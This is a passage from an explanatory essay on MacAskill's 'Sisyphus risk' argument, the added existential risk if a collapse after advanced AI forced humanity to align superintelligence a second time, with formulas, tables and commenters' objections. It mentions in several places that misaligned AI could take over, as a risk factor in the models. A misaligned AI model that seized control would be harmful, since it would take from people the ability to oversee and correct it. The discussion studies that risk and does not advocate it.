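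Another commenter thinks superintelligence would almost certainly solve climate change, so the risk from warming comes almost entirely before AI. Limiting warming would therefore do little to prevent a collapse after a safe transition. The commenter is less sure that superintelligence would remove the danger of nuclear war, since several armed powers might still distrust one another.

### Would aligned superintelligence prevent a collapse?

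One objection to MacAskill's argument is that a world with aligned superintelligence would not collapse. Such a system could detect new pathogens, design vaccines in hours and help governments settle disputes, and a misaligned one would already have taken over. McAleese assumes this, arguing that an aligned superintelligence would by definition pose no existential risk and would be powerful enough to remove all the others.

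MacAskill thinks this is too optimistic, at least in the short term. He can imagine many worlds in which several governments or companies control superintelligent systems, cooperate badly and deploy the systems hastily. In those worlds, AI might improve disease monitoring but also make biological weapons cheaper, autonomous weapons more destabilising and crises faster. He accepts that everyone might eventually trust one stable, aligned system to overrule national governments, but he expects plenty of room for very large mistakes in the first few decades.

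The definition of alignment supports him on this point. An aligned system does what its makers or users intend, and the users might intend to win a war. If two hostile governments each had a perfectly aligned superintelligence, each system would help its own side, and alignment would not guarantee peace. The objection works best if there is only one such system, or if every system also cares about everyone's safety.

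MacAskill states this reply clearly in his draft but, as one reader noticed, offers little argument for it. A participant who had been frustrated by the opposite assumption for 20 years could not recall a good essay on the subject. They suspected the assumption came partly from Eliezer Yudkowsky's first approach to alignment, building a single superintelligence with authority over the whole world. If that plan had worked, the system would have dealt with the other dangers. Companies today are instead building many competing systems.

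How much danger remains also depends on how long the world stays vulnerable. If the chance of a catastrophic setback were the same each year, the total chance, *q*, would be:

| Yearly chance of a setback | Vulnerable for 10 years | For 30 years | For 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

MacAskill's illustrative *q* of 10% could therefore represent a decade of serious danger or a century of mild danger. Superintelligence might greatly shorten the vulnerable period by speeding up the building of defences.

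Robots could shorten it too. The commenter who pointed out that robots don't catch diseases argued that a pandemic could set technology back a century only if it struck before robots could do most human work, because after that robots would keep the mines, power stations and factories running. The commenter therefore thought MacAskill's 10% chance of a setback from a pandemic was too high.

This is a strong reply for pandemics. Cotra counts AI as self-sufficient if it could keep running and growing after a plague killed everyone. That same ability would make a takeover by misaligned AI hard to reverse, but if the AI were aligned, survivors of a plague would still have working industry. The danger from pandemics would then be concentrated in the years when AI could already help people make pathogens but could not yet run the economy. Nobody knows how long that period would last, and it could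 begin before anyone had solved alignment.

Robots would give much less protection in a war. Missiles can destroy power stations, chip factories and data centres whether people or machines run them. Each side would also have good reason to target the other's AI, so the side that relied more on its machines might lose more.

Settlements in space would protect against both war and pandemics. Simon argued that once people had founded civilisations too far apart to affect one another, the danger of a general collapse would fall dramatically. If each of three independent settlements had a 10% chance of collapsing, the chance that all three would collapse would be 0.1³, or 0.1%. A surviving settlement could send its aligned systems to the others, so nobody would have to solve alignment again.

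But settlements might not become independent for a long time. Two commenters thought that even with advanced AI, a robust civilisation on several planets would be hard and slow to build, particularly without a way to copy human minds into computers. MacAskill agreed, and estimated that energy use could double about 40 times before civilisation needed to move beyond the solar system. That would take about 40 years at one doubling a year, or two centuries at one every five years.

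Growth could reach that limit long after people had settled Mars or the asteroids, so his figure is a better guide to when they would need to reach other stars than to when they would be safe. A settlement on Mars could survive a plague on Earth once it could make its own food, air and spare parts. An enemy on Earth with rockets could still attack it, so war would remain a danger for longer.

### How large a setback would force a rerun?

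Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has worked with MacAskill on the effects of advanced AI, suggested in a comment that ten years could be enough, rather than the 100 in MacAskill's definition of a setback. He also thinks smaller setbacks are more likely.

The 100-year threshold can also include setbacks that would not make people face the alignment problem again. Another participant pointed out that if a catastrophe came more than 100 years after people had built aligned superintelligence, technology could fall back a century and they would still have it. Suppose they first built it in 2040. A war in 2045 that set technology back ten years would return them to 2035, before they had solved the problem, but a war in 2160 that set it back a hundred years would return them to 2060, when aligned systems were already 20 years old. Measured in years, a setback makes people solve alignment again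 only if it is longer than the time since they first solved it.

A collapse would not set all technology back by the same number of years, though. Cotton-Barratt noted that after smaller setbacks, people would have to ask exactly what had been lost. A war might destroy the few factories that make the most advanced chips but leave hospitals, universities and most computers intact. This would set back only chip-making, by perhaps ten years. If engineers still had the weights of an aligned system, they could run it again on the remaining chips.

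The critic of the 100-year line proposed asking whether people have lost every aligned superintelligence they built. This test fits the argument much better, because people would have to build one again only if they had none left. By this standard, a brief war that destroyed every copy would also be more serious than a plague that killed half the world but left the data centres running.

Even this test is too simple in some cases. One aligned system running slowly on salvaged chips might give good advice but be unable to protect anyone from a rival's new, misaligned system. Survivors might also have a copy of an aligned system but be unable to tell whether someone had altered it. And if all the systems were gone but the engineers who built them were alive, a second attempt would be much safer than one by people who had only read about the technology.

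Shorter setbacks therefore make a second run more likely but less dangerous. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a ten-year setback that destroys every aligned system, and the surviving engineers face a *p2* of 3%. The added risk is 0.6%. A 5% chance of a hundred-year setback with a *p2* of 15% adds 0.75%. These numbers are invented, but they show why smaller setbacks could matter about as much as larger ones, even if they were much easier to recover from.

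Before advanced AI, a ten-year setback is the most likely to provide useful extra time. Almost no researchers would forget what they knew, and *n* would be close to zero. But a war or pandemic big enough to cause a ten-year setback would probably also cut research budgets and make governments less willing to cooperate, so people might be less able to use the extra time well.

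## How much does a possible second run add to total existential risk?

With MacAskill's illustrative numbers, a possible second run adds 0.5 to 2 percentage points to total existential risk. That is well below Ord's 10% estimate for AI and well above his 0.1% estimate for nuclear war. The true figure could be much smaller if surviving the first run is evidence that alignment is easy, or if collapses severe enough to force a rerun almost never happen.

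### One setback

Humanity can suffer an existential catastrophe in the first run, with probability *p1*. It can also survive the first run, suffer a catastrophic setback with probability *q*, and then fail in the second run with probability *p2*. Adding the two possibilities gives a total risk of

*p1* + (1 − *p1*) × *q* × *p2*

The part after the plus sign is Sisyphus risk. MacAskill works it out for several sets of numbers:

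| Case | *p1* | *q* | *p2* | Risk the second run adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes, using Ord's total | 17% | 10% | 17% | 1.4 points |
| AI only, equally dangerous runs | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.9 points |
| AI only, riskier second run | 5% | 10% | 20% | 1.9 points |

In the top row, total risk rises from 17% to 18.4%, a relative increase of about 8%, which MacAskill rounds to 10%. The bottom row has the lowest first-run risk. Its second run adds the most, almost 40% as much risk as AI poses the first time, because he expects a recovered society to handle AI worse than ours.

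He also applies the formula to single causes of collapse. If there is a 5% chance that a nuclear war after the arrival of advanced AI causes a setback, and the rerun carries a 10% risk, the war adds 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 percentage points. This is five times Ord's direct figure for nuclear war. For engineered pandemics, a 10% chance of a setback adds one point to Ord's 3.3%. The relative increase is far larger for nuclear war mainly because Ord's figure for it is so low. These calculations leave out the factor 1 − *p1*, but if the first-run risk is 10%, including it would only lower the 0.5 points to 0.45.

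A more important omission is that MacAskill's formula assumes civilisation always recovers. If it fails to recover with probability *n*, the addition becomes

(1 − *p1*) × *q* × (*n* + (1 − *n*) × *p2*)

With *n* at 5% and the other three values at 10%, the setback adds 1.3 percentage points instead of 0.9. So even a small chance of permanent collapse matters when the second run's risk is only moderate.

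### Repeated setbacks

The second run could also end in a setback, and so could the third. MacAskill handles this by assuming that every run has the same risk *p* of existential catastrophe and the same chance *q* of a setback if it avoids one. Let *E* be the probability that humanity eventually suffers an existential catastrophe. After a setback people are back where they started, so they face *E* again:

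*E* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *E*

Solving for *E* gives

*E* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*q*)

The same reasoning gives the average number of runs, which is 1 / (1 − (1 − *p*)*q*). With *p* at 10%, the results are:

| Chance of a setback (*q*) | Total risk, at most one setback | Total risk, unlimited setbacks | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.9% | 11.0% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 14.5% | 18.2% | 1.8 |
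| 90% | 18.1% | 52.6% | 5.3 |

At MacAskill's usual *q* of 10%, third and later runs add very little to total risk. They add a lot if setbacks are likely. As *q* approaches 100%, eventual catastrophe becomes almost certain, however safe each run is.

The formula can also allow for later runs that are riskier than the first. The added risk is then (1 − *p1*) × *q* × *p2* / (1 − (1 − *p2*)*q*). If the first run has a 5% risk (*p1*), each later run has a 20% risk (*p2*), and *q* is 10%, the added risk is 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.9 if only one setback is possible.

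### Is it better to prevent setbacks or make AI safer?

People who want to lower total risk could try to reduce *p*, for example by working on alignment, or *q*, for example by preventing wars. In the model with unlimited setbacks, taking one point off *p* lowers *E* in proportion to 1 − *q*, and taking one point off *q* lowers it in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). The table shows how many times more a one-point cut in *p* achieves than a one-point cut in *q*:

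| Risk in each run (*p*) | *q* = 10% | *q* = 50% | *q* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.9 | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 4.8 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Lowering *p* usually does more good than lowering *q* by the same amount, because *p* applies to every run, while *q* only adds runs. When *p* is 10%, lowering *q* by a percentage point does more good only if *q* is above 91%. Preventing setbacks becomes more important as *p* rises towards 50%, because each extra run is more dangerous. Above 50%, it becomes less important as *p* rises, because fewer civilisations survive the first run to have a second.

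MacAskill thinks setbacks deserve attention well before the two are equal. He asks when cutting *q* by one percentage point is worth at least a tenth as much as cutting *p* by one point. If *p* is 10%, this is true once *q* reaches 10%. If *p* is between about 11% and 89%, it is true for any *q*.

One commenter doubted that equal cuts in percentage points were the right comparison, because doubling the money spent on alignment research might remove a fixed share of the AI risk, however large that risk is. If we compare equal shares instead, removing a tenth of *p* is still worth ten times as much as removing a tenth of *q* when both are 10%, but the two are worth about the same when *q* is 53%. Neither comparison includes the cost of reducing each risk, and a war might be much easier or much harder to prevent than a takeover.

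### Chance or ignorance

The most serious objection to these figures came from Simon, who asked what a 10% risk means. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing tails, and so does a coin with either two heads or two tails if nobody knows which. If the first toss lands heads, the fair coin still has a 50% chance of tails on the next toss, but the other coin can't land tails.

Alignment might be like the second coin. Simon's example is that enough data might let developers align any system by brute force. If that is true, it will work every time, so a society that has solved alignment once will solve it again. The 10% would then describe only our ignorance, and survivors of the first run would face no risk from the second.

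Another commenter added that most real cases lie in between, because we can think several levels of risk possible without being sure of any. The table compares four possibilities that all give a first-run risk of 10%, with a 10% chance of a setback:

| What the world might be like | Risk in the second run | Risk the second run adds |
|---|---|---|
| Every run has a 10% chance of failure | 10% | 0.9 points |
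| Half of possible worlds have a 1% chance, half have 19% | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| One world in five has a 50% chance, the rest none | 5.6% | 0.5 points |
| One world in ten always fails, the rest never do | 0% | 0 points |

In the third row, 10% of all possible worlds fail and another 10% are difficult worlds that survive by luck. Those lucky worlds make up one ninth of the 90% that survive. Each has a 50% chance of failing on a second run, so the second-run risk is 5.6%.

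In general, the second run adds *q* × (*p* − *p*² − *s*²), where *s*² is the variance of the risk across the possible worlds. The more the risk differs between these worlds, the more survivors learn from having survived.

The rule assumes that the second society would be as good at aligning AI as the first. If it were less careful, it might always fail in a difficult world and fail one time in ten in an easy one. In the third row, survivors have an 11% chance of living in a difficult world, so their risk would be 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.1, or 20%. That would add 1.8 percentage points to total risk, twice as much as in the top row. Surviving once is evidence about how hard alignment is, but much weaker evidence that a poorer society with fewer researchers would succeed at it. Simon's own example has the same problem, because a recovered society might not have enough data for the brute-force method.

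MacAskill called the objection a great point and agreed that the risk of takeover should be lower in a second run than in the first. But he replied that the objection also weakens the case for working on alignment today. Alignment work achieves nothing if takeover is certain or impossible whatever people do, so only worlds where the work could change the outcome should guide decisions.

The third row shows how much this helps his argument. Alignment work can make a difference only in the one world in five where the outcome is open. Cutting the risk there by one percentage point would lower total risk by about 0.19 points, compared with 0.99 if every world had a 10% risk. Cutting *q* by one point would lower total risk by 0.05 points instead of 0.09. Preventing setbacks therefore loses less than half of its value, while alignment work loses about four-fifths. This answers the question of what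 to work on, but a possible second run still adds less to total risk than his original figures suggest.

One commenter rejected part of the reply, arguing that a world where takeover is very unlikely whatever people do is still worth thinking about, because wars and pandemics would then be the main threats to the future. MacAskill drew a similar conclusion about pandemics. Whether somebody releases an engineered pathogen in a given decade seems to depend largely on luck, so surviving one period is weaker evidence about surviving the next.

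Nobody knows how much of the AI risk is chance and how much is ignorance. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds*, discusses a model in which humanity survives if at least one of several layers of protection holds. He separates risk from uncertainty and warns about the limits of such simple models. He also argues that someone with no reason to favour one outcome over another should put the chance of catastrophe higher than it first appears, because of how the layers relate to one another. Both the 10% in the table and its division between chance and ignorance are therefore uncertain.

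This reassurance does not apply to a collapse before advanced AI. No first run would have happened, so the recovered society could not treat its survival as evidence that alignment is easy. If it were as capable as ours, it would face the full 10% risk in every row of the table.

### When danger builds up every year

MacAskill's formulas give each run a single risk, however long it lasts. Arepo's 2025 essay instead uses a yearly risk, so a slower recovery is a more dangerous one. The chance that civilisation number *k* succeeds, counting ours as number 1, is

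(1 − *r*)^(*N* × *f*^(*k* − 1))

Here *r* is the yearly chance of a collapse, *N* is the number of years our civilisation needs to get through the time of perils, and *f* is resource friction, the factor by which each collapse slows the next civilisation down. Success means settling other stars without another collapse on the way. Our civilisation has already got through 80 of those years, so its exponent is *N* − 80.

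Arepo counts *N* from 1945. The shortest value, 120 years, leaves about 40 years. Those 40 years are twice Elon Musk's estimate of the time needed to build a colony on Mars. The longest value, 360 years, comes from an informal poll of five people. The lower yearly risks, 0.1% and 0.3%, come from adding up published estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

The highest estimate, 1.6% a year, comes from near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even, and Vasily Arkhipov was the only one of three senior officers on a Soviet submarine to oppose a nuclear launch. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided not to report an apparent American missile strike. Arepo puts the chance of avoiding war at 67% for the danger Kennedy saw, 70% for the submarine and 75% for the false alarm. Multiplied together, these give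 a 35% chance of avoiding war, equivalent to a risk of 1.3% a year over 80 years. Arepo raises this to 1.6% to allow for other incidents. The method depends on guesses about what other people would have done, and it counts some danger twice if Kennedy's estimate already allowed for accidents at sea.

The table gives the chance of success with an *N* of 120. The column for a friction of 1 isn't in Arepo's essay, but it separates the harm of starting again from the harm of depleted resources.

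| Yearly risk of collapse | Our civilisation, 40 years left | Second civilisation, friction 1 | Friction 1.4 | Friction 4 | Friction 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 89% | 84% | 62% | 15% |
| 0.3% | 89% | 70% | 60% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 1.6% | 52% | 14% | 6% | less than 0.1% | almost 0% |

Starting again would add existential risk even if resources were as plentiful as before. Arepo points out that a new civilisation would have to get through its own versions of the Cuban missile crisis to return to today's technology. At a risk of 0.1% a year, repeating those 80 years adds about seven percentage points of risk, and a friction of 1.4 adds another five.

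If each collapse multiplies friction by 1.4 (more exactly, the square root of 2), it reaches 4 for the fifth civilisation and 16 for the ninth. Arepo assigns these values to the fourth and fifth civilisations, which makes mild friction look more damaging than the formula implies. The essay also gives 87% instead of 89% for our own civilisation at 0.3% a year.

Arepo measures the harm of a collapse as a share of the harm of extinction. In the top row, a friction of 16 cuts the chance of success from 96% to 15%, so the collapse is about 85% as bad as extinction. With a friction of 1.4 it is about 12% as bad. These figures count only the next civilisation's chance. If people always recover, later civilisations get their own attempts, and the chance that one of them eventually succeeds is above 99% for a friction of 1.4, about 67% for 4, and still 15% for 16. In this model, heavy friction therefore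 does the most damage to the chance of eventual success, but Arepo says friction is hard to estimate even to within a factor of ten.

### Which kind of danger is AI?

In Bostrom's terms, nuclear war is a state risk, which adds up every year, so the yearly formula suits it well. An AI takeover is closer to a step risk, because the danger comes only when a society builds systems capable of taking control.

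A 10% risk once per attempt and a 0.1% risk every year for 105 years are the same for our civilisation, but very different for a slower one:

| Friction | Years in the time of perils | Total risk at 0.1% a year | Total risk at 10% per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 420 | 34% | 10% |
| 16 | 1,680 | 81% | 10% |

MacAskill's formula is therefore better for AI, and Arepo's is better for the wars and pandemics that a society would have to survive while recovering. Arepo's yearly rates include about 0.07% for AI, so they probably overstate how much friction adds to the danger from AI.

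In a comment on the essay, Arepo asked whether people solve alignment once or must solve it again for each new generation of AI. In the second case, the danger would return with each generation, but slower development would not multiply it, because the same number of generations would be spread over more years. Any danger from systems already in use would grow with time, however, for example if criminals or hostile states could steal them.

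With a yearly risk of 0.1% and a friction of 1.4, some later civilisation almost certainly succeeds. If every attempt also began with a 10% chance of a permanent AI takeover, the chance of eventual success would fall to about 88%. The next attempt accounts for most of the lost 12 points, and repeated collapses add less than two.

### More detailed models

*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* describes three versions of Arepo's earlier models, in which civilisation moves between states such as preindustrial, industrial and multiplanetary. In the simplest, a civilisation's chances don't depend on how many collapses came before it. In the second, the chances can decline with each collapse. The third follows the time of perils year by year so that it can include smaller setbacks.

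The third model shows how even an economic depression could matter. If the risk of collapse is 0.2% a year, a depression that costs ten years of progress adds about 2% to the chance of collapsing before people settle other planets. If a collapse would cut the chance of long-run success by 20%, the depression lowers that chance by about 0.4%. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* presents these numbers only as a rough indication of scale.

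Suppose a civilisation in its time of perils has a 50% chance of reaching the stars, a 10% chance of extinction and a 40% chance of collapse, with a 90% chance of recovering after a collapse. If it faces the same odds after each recovery, its overall chance of success, *x*, is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 × *x*, so *x* is about 78%. This is the same kind of equation as MacAskill's, with more states.

Arepo turned the models into two calculators, a simple one that runs on a web page and a fuller one with around 65 settings. In an early trial of the simple calculator, which Arepo warned readers not to take too seriously, humanity had a 52% chance of becoming interstellar from its present state, 27% after a fall to industrial technology and 23% after a fall to preindustrial technology. By the measure in the 2025 essay, the preindustrial collapse was 56% as bad as extinction. In the discussion of MacAskill's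 draft, Arepo suggested using the same calculator for Sisyphus risk by letting its multiplanetary state stand for the state after advanced AI.

These models include little detail about AI, as *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* acknowledges. They also leave out what people could learn from surviving. If humanity reached its hundredth civilisation without either dying out or reaching the stars, both outcomes would look very unlikely in any one run. Arepo decided against including such lessons because the models are meant to guide decisions using what people know now. But Simon's objection doesn't depend on future knowledge. The 5.6% in the third row of the earlier table follows from what we believe today, so a model of a setback after AI should include it.

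### Are severe collapses too unlikely to matter?

Vasco Grilo thinks a severe collapse without advanced AI is so unlikely that models like these make little practical difference. He put the yearly risk of human extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion, and the risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes and terrorism lower still. His more relevant estimate for collapse is a 0.0003% chance that the climatic effects of a nuclear war kill half of the world's people before 2050. If *q* were that low, and both runs had a 10% risk, the second run would add about 0.00003 percentage points. He also doubts that a pandemic would destroy much infrastructure, because people would have to be too frightened to maintain it, and he thinks a pandemic deadly enough to cause that is very unlikely.

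Grilo argues that a second catastrophe would be as unlikely as the first, so the chance of both would be a tiny number multiplied by itself. This is true of two nuclear wars, but not of a rerun of AI risk. His low estimates leave out advanced AI, and the second catastrophe in MacAskill's argument is an AI takeover, which few people consider astronomically unlikely. Only *q* would be tiny, which would still be enough to make Sisyphus risk negligible.

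So much confidence in Grilo's estimate of *q* is hard to justify. At a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 would be about 2.5%. His estimate would then mean that only about one such war in 8,000 would kill half of humanity through its effect on the climate, and nobody has seen how the climate responds to a large nuclear war. If there were even a 1% chance that the true value of *q* was 1%, the overall probability would be at least 0.01%, about 30 times his estimate. Arepo was also highly sceptical of single probabilities for events about which people have almost no information.

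His estimate also stops at 2050 and covers a world like today's, whereas MacAskill's *q* concerns a time when AI may have made pathogens easier to design and arsenals much larger. But AI might also make those dangers easier to control, and MacAskill assumed 10% to illustrate the formula and did not calculate it. The gap between 0.0003% and 10% affects the size of Sisyphus risk more than anything else in the model.

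Michael Dickens, who commented on Arepo's essay, agreed that the subject deserved more work but doubted that collapses matter nearly as much as extinction. He wanted to see which assumptions would make preventing them a higher priority than AI safety. Arepo replied with a rough calculation. If the risk of collapse is 1% to 2% a year, the chance of a collapse within 20 years is about 18% to 33%. If a collapse lowers the chance of long-run success by 10%, the expected loss is about 2% to 3%. That loss is larger than cautious estimates of AI risk but far smaller than the most pessimistic ones. The result depends on a yearly collapse risk far above most published estimates. At 0.1% a year, the same calculation gives a loss of 0.2%.

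### What if the danger never ends?

All of these models have a way out. A civilisation that gets through the time of perils reaches a state in which the risk is very low. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, asks what the future is worth if the risk does not fall that far or that soon. He assumes a 20% risk of extinction per century during the perilous period and calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like the present one:

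| Length of the perilous period | 1% risk per century afterwards | 0.1% afterwards | 0.01% afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Reducing risk is enormously valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the period afterwards is very safe. A second run would effectively lengthen the dangerous period, so these figures support the worry that a setback could destroy much of the future's expected value. They also show that preventing a setback is worth much less if the world would never have become safe anyway.

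Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting the danger to fall, one of which is that humanity will become wiser. He replies that even uniting all countries would do too little. China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so a world government that cared equally about everyone would have fewer than seven times as many people to protect as either has now.

The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offers another reason, which Thorstad thinks is probably the best. As people get richer, they gain less from consuming more and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the risks that worry people most come from new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could be used to send one towards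 it. The model also describes what an ideal society would spend, but each real country has a reason to leave the spending to others.

Settling space matters most in Arepo's model, where reaching other stars counts as success. Thorstad accepts that settlements would protect people from natural disasters, but Ord puts total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 per century. Most of the existential risk he estimates comes from AI and engineered pandemics, and distance protects people much less from a hostile AI that can travel between settlements.

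If the risk per century stays constant forever, catastrophe is eventually certain, so a second run can change when it happens but can't add to the total risk. Even at 1% per century, the chance of catastrophe within 10,000 years is about 63%, which makes an extra percentage point from a second run look small. The risk MacAskill adds for a second run is therefore meaningful only if some societies reach lasting safety.

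That condition is demanding. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting another billion years, existential risk would have to average less than about 2 in a million per century (Thorstad 2023, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*).

The same paper shows why removing one danger is worth less when people face others. Two biosecurity researchers, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, had assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years, and estimated that a $250 billion programme against pandemics could cost between 13 cents and $5 for each year of life it saved. When Thorstad added a total risk of 20% per century to their calculation, the cost rose to between $50 and $200. Preventing a setback is likewise worth less if the people it saves would soon face other catastrophes.

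Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI ends the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks, because it raises questions too large for the paper. MacAskill's model depends heavily on a similar possibility, in which people align superintelligence and then govern the world well enough to avoid another collapse.
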